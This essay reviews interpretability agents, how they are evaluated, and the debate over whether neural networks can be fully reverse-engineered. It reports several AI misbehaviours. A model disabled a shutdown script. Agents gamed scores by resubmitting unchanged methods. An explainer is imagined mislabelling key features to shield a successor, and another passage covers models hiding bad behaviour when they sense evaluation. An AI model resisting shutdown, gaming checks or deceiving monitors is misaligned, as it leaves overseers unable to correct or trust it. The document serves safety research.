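### How an interpretability agent works

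An interpretability agent is a language-model agent whose tools are interpretability methods. It looks at one component of another model, proposes what the component does, designs an intervention to test the proposal, runs it, and revises the proposal if the test fails.

In one example from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 studied how Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model, adds three numbers. Each attention step in the model has several heads, each of which collects information from earlier positions in its own way. The agent saw that one head attended mainly to the third number, and proposed that the head carried this number to the end of the prompt, where the model writes the answer. If so, removing the head should make many sums wrong.

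Removing the head changed nothing. The agent then proposed that the head was a backup for two others, and this time the test supported its explanation. In the researchers' own measurements, the model got 41% of sums right without the other two heads and 12% without all three. Someone who had only looked at where the head attended would probably have kept the first explanation.

When it ran on Claude, the agent explained eight of this circuit's ten components correctly and two partly. It got six right with GPT-5.4 and only one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often treated a component as important because its activations pointed towards the right answer, even when the model being studied worked just as well without it.

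### Where the agents fail

For their main test, Khan and colleagues needed circuits with a known explanation, so they used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow short written programs. Each transformer's program shows what its components should do. The agent received the circuit and a few inputs and outputs, but not the program. It had to choose one of five labels for each component, describe it in words, and state what the whole circuit computes.

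| Model | Correct labels | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always choosing the commonest label would have scored 44%, so the labels are informative. The descriptions are much less reliable.

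One of the circuits calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For "c, x, a" it gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One component marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and another averages the marks. The second component attends equally to every position, but an agent described it as attending mostly to the x's. An average taken only over the x's would always be 1. The agent had tested its description by removing the component and checking whether the output got worse, which would have happened under either description.

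The three commercial models rarely made mistakes in forming hypotheses, but they had trouble testing them. Nearly all the hypotheses that the researchers checked by hand followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half its code failed to run, while Claude's code usually ran but its tests were weaker. Better tools could probably prevent many of the coding errors, such as lists of the wrong size.

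Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without prescribing a procedure. It intervened on the network in only 15, observed the activations without intervening in 12, and guessed from the examples without loading the network in four. Yet it identified what the circuit computed in 77% of cases, as often as the structured agent did. A correct description of what a circuit computes is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned anything about the circuit.

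### Telling a discovery from a recalled answer

An agent can also get the right answer from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits already explained in published papers. The agent made an average of 14 tool calls per component, and GPT-5 compared its explanations with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better than Claude did when it answered in a single pass from one fixed batch of results.

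The best-known of these circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit, it listed the attention heads by layer and number and described what each one did, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the answer.

This would have been easy to miss because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and gave explanations that didn't perfectly match the paper.

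To see how much Claude relied on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed each experimental result with a shuffled copy of itself:

$$(1 - \alpha) \times \text{original} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled}.$$

If Claude were only reciting from memory, its score should have stayed the same even at $\alpha = 1$. The score hardly changed up to about $\alpha = 0.7$ and then fell sharply, so memory can't account for the whole score. Below 0.7, Claude could have been relying on memory or could still have made out the pattern through the noise.

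A safer test uses circuits with no published explanation. Khan and colleagues left out the Mary and John task for this reason, and chose an addition circuit that researchers described only after the commercial models' training data ended. An agent may still guess well, since Claude could produce a plausible mechanism for another of the six circuits without seeing any results. An agent would find it harder to guess a measurement, such as how far accuracy falls when three particular heads are removed together.

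### When the human explanation is incomplete

Scoring an agent against published explanations assumes that those explanations are right. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that rejected the published description would have lost marks for a reasonable conclusion.

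Careful explanations can also be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving small networks trained on problems in group theory, a branch of algebra. One team explained the networks' algorithm in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

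Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a score that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The size of the change serves as a distance between the heads. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance from the others in its group and $b$ its average distance from the nearest other group. The head's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

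A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$ scores 0.75, and a head closer to another group than to its own scores below zero. On the Mary and John circuit, the average score was 0.21 for the published groups, 0.03 for the agent's groups and −0.28 for random groups. The agent had found some real structure, but less than people had.

On four of the five circuits tested this way, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the published groupings. But the score only measures whether heads belong together, not whether the agent describes each group correctly.

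### Newer models with a larger search

Later models still misread their own experiments. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the best entry for a given concept, such as "cat" or "Portuguese", among the 131,072 entries of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. The agents could write test texts and see which entries were active. The researchers then compared each agent's choice with one human experts had picked.

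Kimi K3 had the highest overall score of the agents, 65.8 against the experts' 85.6, and Claude Opus 5 was close behind. The agents were good at finding entries that were active on the right texts and inactive on similar ones, with the best agent scoring 92.9 and the experts 98.9. They did much worse at finding entries that changed what the model wrote, where the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts 57.8.

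For "cat", Opus 5 found an entry that was strongly active on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that the entry was active on these too, and rejected it because it seemed to detect the letters c-a-t. The same model was less careful with "Portuguese". It tested an entry on matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, and chose it even though it was more active on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). Steering with that entry produced no Portuguese.

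An agent can improve on the experts' choices. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol picked a different entry that steered the model slightly better than theirs, although it was much less active on Portuguese text.

### Research that comes with a score

AI agents do better when an automatic measure tells them whether they have succeeded. The strongest evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each benchmark, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

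$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would score 0.5. The researchers took the geometric mean of the scores on several benchmarks, so an agent that ignored one benchmark would score zero overall.

The winning methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they still worked on larger models. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed methods, the best agent method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because their figure is the best of about 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. However, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

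Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that people can already measure, and explanations of a network are harder to score. Two explanations can both be correct at different levels of detail, and an explanation can fit every test while describing the wrong mechanism, as with the circuit that counts x's. When investigators look for an aim that nobody planted, they also have no known answer to check their findings against.

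Agents also exploit weak scoring methods. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky result. Scores for feature labels may be especially easy to exploit, since even partly random autoencoders scored well.

Agents may not benefit from looking inside a model. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which interpretability agents did not clearly do better with current tools for reading activations than by studying the model's behaviour alone.

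### Explainers that improve with their subjects

The case for optimism is that agents should get better at this work as their general ability improves. In Tan and colleagues' test, the agents' scores closely followed the models' rankings on a general index of ability. If each generation of AI could explain the next, only slightly more capable one, people would never have to explain an AGI-scale system without help.

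*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of this plan. Agent 0, which people have checked, gathers the evidence that Agent 1 is safe. Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. An experiment by Chen and colleagues resembles one step of this process. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 improved its successor's measured behaviour, but it didn't have to explain how the successor worked.

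If each assessment in a chain like this depended on the one before and had a 95% chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right only about 60% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the errors would also be hard to notice, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people catch. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here they could come to light only after a dangerous system is already in use.

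#### Explanations too long to check

An agent may produce more explanations than anyone can read. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent used about 758,000 tokens to explain each feature of a small Gemma model. At that rate, explaining the 12 million live features from Claude 3 Sonnet would take about nine trillion tokens, or $9 million at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. A large company could afford that, but one person would need 1,000 years to check the explanations.

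Checking a random sample is much quicker. At ten minutes per label, people could examine 3,000 labels in roughly 500 hours. If they found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one label in 1,000 was wrong. But up to about 12,000 labels could still be wrong, and the sample wouldn't show which ones. Bowkis and colleagues add that a more advanced system might rely on concepts that people can't follow however much time they have.

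#### Errors shared by explainer and subject

A second agent can check the first, but the two may have the same blind spots, especially if they share weights or training data. Suppose an agent misses a harmful mechanism 10% of the time. Three agents with independent errors would all miss it only 0.1% of the time. If half of each agent's misses came from a blind spot that all three share, they would all miss it about 5% of the time.

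The model being investigated could also share the blind spot. Barez and colleagues warn of a loop in which developers use automated explanations to improve a model and then use that model to produce more explanations. Scores could keep rising while the same mistakes became more entrenched.

#### Relying on a system nobody understands

The explainer is itself a large network with unknown aims. Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside because they think unintentional errors are enough to make the plan fail. But an explainer that aimed to protect a harmful successor could label 12 million features honestly and mislabel only the dozen that mattered. A random sample of 3,000 features would have about a 0.3% chance of including even one of them.

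### Checking explanations by what they predict

The best reply to all three objections is that people can test an explanation's predictions without understanding the explanation or trusting its source. A thousand-page account of an agent might imply that suppressing a certain feature will stop the agent from tampering with tests. Anyone with the weights can suppress that feature and check whether the tampering stops.

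Liu and colleagues built their agent around such tests. In the first, a language model uses each explanation to write texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that shouldn't, and software measures whether each text activates it. In the second, the agent has to say which words become more likely when someone turns the feature up. The agent scored 91% on the first test and 67% on the second.

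Testing both ends of a feature matters because what activates it usually differs from what it makes more likely. In the researchers' example, a feature is active on words such as "cat" and makes words such as "cute" more likely. The two ends had different meanings in 71% of the features for which the agent could explain both reliably. A monitor that relies on a label based only on the texts that activate a feature could misjudge the feature's effect.

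The measurements come from the network being explained, so a persuasive explanation can't change them. But language models write the test texts and judge some of the answers, and they could make the tests too easy. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat judgments made by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two models agreed on whether an explanation passed in 87% of cases when judging its account of the promoted words, and in 80% when judging the link between the two ends. Two human researchers who rated 40 features agreed with the system even more often. Barez and colleagues also suggest slipping in mechanisms whose explanation is already known, and some designed to fool the explainer, to measure how often it is wrong.

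As another remedy, Bowkis and colleagues discuss breaking a safety assessment into smaller questions that people can judge. For example, two AI systems might debate a claim so that a person has to decide only the point on which they disagree. This helps if the smaller questions are easier. But someone still has to combine the answers, and several reassuring answers provide little more evidence than one if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

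Predictions are easiest to test for behaviour that people can produce safely and often. Investigators can't safely give a system control of a power grid to test an explanation of its aims, so they would have to use a simulation. They could rely less on labels by starting from a dangerous action in the simulation and testing every feature that affects it, including those with harmless labels. A dozen mislabelled features would then be much harder to hide, provided that the simulation activated them.

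## Whether complete reverse engineering is an achievable goal

Testing an explanation's predictions shows only whether it holds in the cases tested. Complete reverse engineering would need an explanation that holds for every input, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can find one for a large model. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the goal is worth pursuing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has set a less demanding target for 2027. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has stopped aiming for near-complete explanations, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the search rested on a mistaken assumption.

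### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, and compares its value to that of debugging. If a program produces invoices that are too low, a programmer could change lines at random until the tests passed, but that might only hide the fault. If she follows the calculation step by step, she will see that the function skips the first item. Similarly, when a developer trains a model until it stops lying in tests, the test results don't show whether the model has become honest or has learned to lie only outside tests, but someone who understood the mechanism could tell.

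The main obstacle has long been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) described resolving it as the foundation for everything else he hoped interpretability would achieve. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate the concepts after training, while Gao's team tried to train models with less superposition from the start.

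### Models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which almost every weight is zero. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron is connected to every number in the residual stream, so the model can spread one concept over hundreds of numbers without needing extra connections. When each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept uses them up, so the model performs better if it keeps the concept in one place.

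The researchers trained the models, which resemble GPT-2, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used software to search for the smallest circuit that could perform it while every other part of the model stayed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

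The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 parts and nine connections. At each position, an early layer computes a "detector", which is positive at any opening quotation mark, and a "type", which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. If the text opens with a double mark, the head copies a positive number and the model writes a double mark.

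A circuit for closing lists was more revealing because it predicted a mistake. Python lists can contain other lists, and a list inside a list needs two closing brackets at the end. In simplified form, the model estimates how deeply the lists are nested from

$$\text{depth signal} = \frac{\text{opening brackets so far}}{\text{tokens so far}}.$$

Suppose the model writes two closing brackets when the signal is above 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets and ten tokens gives a signal of 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the same list grows to 20 tokens, the signal falls to 0.1, and we would expect the model to write only one closing bracket by mistake. The real model did make this mistake on long lists, even with all its other parts working normally, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

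The explanation predicted a failure on inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit, which is strong evidence that it is right. But they chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. An investigator looking for an unknown harmful aim would have no such examples.

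Fixing the other parts at their averages is also a fairly lenient test. A stricter test would let those parts take any value they have in ordinary use, and the team says its circuits don't fully pass such tests.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are individually interpretable, far more than in ordinary models. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which makes the share of all parameters explained look larger. In a model where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, the share of nonzero weights explained is a better measure of progress.

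### What readability costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this inefficiency comes from AI chips, which are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers and run only slightly faster when most of the numbers are zero. If an ordinary training run cost $100 million, training a sparse model of the same ability would cost $10 billion to $100 billion at that ratio, and running it would also cost far more. The ratio comes from small models and could be different for larger ones.

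Gao and colleagues found that making a sparse model wider without adding nonzero weights improved its ability and readability. However, they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many weights. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

They suggest two ways around this. One is to build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and learn which kinds of circuit to look for in larger models. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's activations for quotation-mark type and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more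 likely to write a single quotation mark after text that had opened with a double one. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

A bridge might let developers study one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, without making the whole model sparse. But both tests involved simple punctuation in an ordinary four-layer model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project a very ambitious bet and says that large parts of even the sparse models remain unexplained.

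### Amodei's target for 2027

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He wanted a check like an MRI scan that would probably reveal a model's weaknesses, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable version within five to ten years. He wanted to hurry because he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

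A scan of this kind would fall well short of complete reverse engineering. An auditor might find a tendency to deceive without explaining how the model does arithmetic, just as a doctor can find a tumour without explaining every cell. Researchers could therefore reach Amodei's target even if they fail to reach Gao's.

As of December 2026, Anthropic has between a few weeks and about a year left to meet its "by 2027" goal, depending on whether that means the start or the end of 2027. Its methods have improved considerably since the essay. The Jacobian lens is much faster than circuit tracing, and researchers have used it to find signs of planted aims and deceit, though they chose cases where they already knew the aim or had seen the behaviour.

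These results show that interpretability can detect some serious problems. Showing that it can reliably detect most problems would require a detection rate, measured on problems the auditors didn't know about, and a false alarm rate. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published either for its current models, and the 2025 blind test was far too small to estimate them. Based on the public evidence, the target is still some way off.

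### Why Nanda's team changed course

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Nanda sees no way to understand AI systems deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman ones.

His team gives its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach to the team, and the successes so far had come from very incomplete understanding. The team also thought it had been measuring progress badly. It had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders more accurate without knowing how much a given improvement in accuracy mattered. It learned more from its practical test on harmful requests.

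The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety, chooses a test task that current models can do, and tries the simplest method first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour in some tests had dropped to zero. Without needing a full explanation of the model, researchers found that the rate rose to about 8% when they subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness.

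In another case, the team studied why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being switched off. While solving maths problems, the model learned that it would shut down before finishing them, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

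This was a sensible way to settle that case, but it depended on the model's written reasoning being honest. Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and a model with the goal of staying running could falsely write that it was confused.

The most common objection is that major discoveries rarely come from working towards a practical test. One commenter on the post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. The team concedes that it may be giving up some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much open-ended research to keep. It argues that more researchers should take the practical approach, but it doesn't want ambitious work to stop.

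Test tasks can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on an easy test but miss strategic deception. Regularly trying to break the detector would help, but only against kinds of deception that someone thinks to try. If Gao's approach worked, it would not depend on guessing the danger in advance.

### Hendrycks's argument from complexity

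In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Meteorologists predict storms and psychologists explain decisions by looking for higher-level patterns, not by tracking every molecule or neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott propose studying AI the same way through representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them, much as steering does.

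Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that an explanation short enough for people to understand cannot fully capture a frontier model's behaviour. Such a model takes up terabytes, and reducing K3's 1.56 terabytes to a one-kilobyte paragraph would shrink it by a factor of about 1.6 billion. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, they reason, people could have built a much smaller model in the first place. A short explanation must therefore leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones.

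That argument works well against short explanations, but a complete explanation could be long. No engineer can remember every line of a computer's operating system, yet engineers can look up and repair any part of it. Much of a model's file probably stores facts, and an explanation could describe how the model looks up a country's capital without listing every capital, though it would need the list to predict a particular answer. So the dispute is about whether a large model divides into parts that people can understand separately. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that it does, and point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers.

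The article also calls the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". For example, Google DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performs one multiple-choice task, and the parts of the model it identified worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

That is too harsh, because *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases where interpretability helped improve models, including an image classifier in 2013 and newer language-model designs inspired by a known type of attention circuit. But none of these cases involved anything close to a complete explanation, so they support Nanda's approach at least as much as Gao's.

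The comparison with weather also has a weakness, because an AI system, unlike the weather, might try to fool the people predicting it. A high-level pattern could predict the system's behavior well for years and then fail when the system had a reason to behave differently. Representation engineering also needs someone to name a concept, such as honesty, which makes it less useful against an aim that nobody has thought of.

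### Finding the smallest circuit is hard

A different challenge comes from the theory of computation. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied networks made only of feed-forward layers. They asked whether such a network contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network, either on one chosen input or on every possible input.

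They proved that both versions are NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Trying every possible circuit is infeasible for all but the smallest networks, since a network with 300 neurons has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible sets of neurons.

The proof turns a well-known hard problem into a search for a circuit. Given a group of people, that problem asks whether $k$ of them all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a four-layer network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They choose the weights so that the network has a working circuit of

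$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

neurons exactly when $k$ such people exist. For six people with nine acquaintances between them, the network has 17 neurons. It has a working circuit of eight neurons if, and only if, some three of the six all know one another. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also solve the problem about acquaintances, for which nobody has found a fast method.

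The problem remains hard even if we accept a slightly larger circuit. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out fast methods that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within any small percentage of its size that the user chooses. Studying only networks with few layers doesn't help either.

It is unclear how much this matters for K3, because the theorems concern the worst case and the networks in the proofs are built to be difficult. Training might produce networks with more helpful structure. The researchers accept this and recommend looking for methods that use such structure, or for designs that restrict what a network can do. Training with mostly zero weights is one such restriction, although nobody has proved that it makes the search easy. Gao's software finds small circuits in practice, but it leaves in unnecessary parts that researchers then remove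 by hand.

People may not need the smallest circuit either. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that some easier goals are achievable. One is to find a circuit that works by itself and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. For a single input, an investigator can do this by putting the neurons in any order and searching for the point at which removing one more makes the circuit fail. Repeatedly halving the search range locates that point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The resulting circuit could still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

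The theory is more troubling for explanations that must cover every input. For some versions of that problem, even checking a proposed circuit is thought to take too long. K3's vocabulary allows about $10^{52}$ ten-token prompts, so nobody could check an explanation by trying them all. A proof about the network might cover them all at once, but if the usual conjectures hold, the theorems rule out a fast method that always finds one. Complete reverse engineering could still be possible for a particular model, but access to every weight doesn't guarantee a practical way to understand them.

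### Several explanations can fit one network

Even a successful search might not settle how a network works. Suppose a network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the left" and "only the right" and combine the results. Both methods give the same output for all four possible input pairs.

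Researchers have searched exhaustively for explanations of tiny networks trained on logic functions. They found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour, and several ways to interpret a single circuit. Incompatible algorithms could also pass a stricter test, in which editing the network's activations always had the effect that each algorithm predicted. The same algorithm could match different parts of the network equally well.

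These results show that standard tests don't always identify a single explanation, but not how often they fail to do so in a large language model. In a network that performs thousands of tasks, the sharing of parts between tasks might rule out many of the alternative explanations, or the network's size might allow even more. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) does report that researchers can obtain different circuits for the same behaviour in a language model, depending on how they carry out the analysis.

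Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two explanations predict the same behaviour for every input and every edit, a safety investigator can use either. The danger is that two explanations may agree only in the cases people have tested. The invoice agent's two possible aims, for example, predict the same behaviour until the agent gets a chance to edit the tests.

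### What the disagreement depends on

Some of the dispute is about how complete an explanation has to be. If a company's agents take 10 million actions a day and an explanation correctly predicts 99.99% of them, it still gets 1,000 wrong each day. That would be excellent for agents that handle invoices, where most mistakes are easy to fix. But if a system could seize control of its operator's computers, one unpredicted action might be enough for it to do so. Nanda proposes combining several imperfect safeguards. This is reasonable if they fail for different reasons, but a capable system that knew about all of them could look for a case that none of them covered.

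The sides also disagree about whether trained networks contain simple mechanisms. The bracket mistake suggests that sparse and ordinary models sometimes use similar mechanisms. Gao and colleagues add that both kinds of model do poorly at predicting the same tokens, but this is weaker evidence, because some tokens would be hard for any model to predict. They acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

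A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raised the intermediate possibility that every small set of inputs might have a good explanation, but all of them together might not. People could then explain any accident after it happened without being able to predict the next one.

Developers might avoid that problem by building models that people can read from the start. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that frontier systems can be understandable by design, though the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Because a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, no company competing to build the strongest model would choose one. It is unclear whether better training methods and chips can reduce the computing power needed enough that a government could require sparse models or a company would accept them.

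Gao's position would be much weaker if sparse models reached GPT-3's ability and their circuits turned out to be as tangled as those of ordinary models. Hendrycks would have reason to reconsider if researchers explained a model of GPT-3's size well enough to replace large parts of it with code written from the explanation, without changing its behavior even on rare inputs.

A large blind trial would test Amodei's target. Auditors could examine 200 models, half of them with a hidden problem of a kind the auditors had never seen. Finding 60 of the 100 problems would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the auditors can detect more than half of problems like these. They would also have to raise few false alarms on the other 100 models. Even a good result would leave some doubt about problems that arise on their own, which may be harder to find than planted ones.

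Nanda's team says it would welcome any complex method that does better than simple ones on an important practical task. The most persuasive case would be a full circuit analysis that found a dangerous aim after prompting, probes and steering had missed it. It would also make sense to return to the more ambitious goal if simple methods kept succeeding in tests but missed problems in real use, provided those problems were small enough to leave time for the work.
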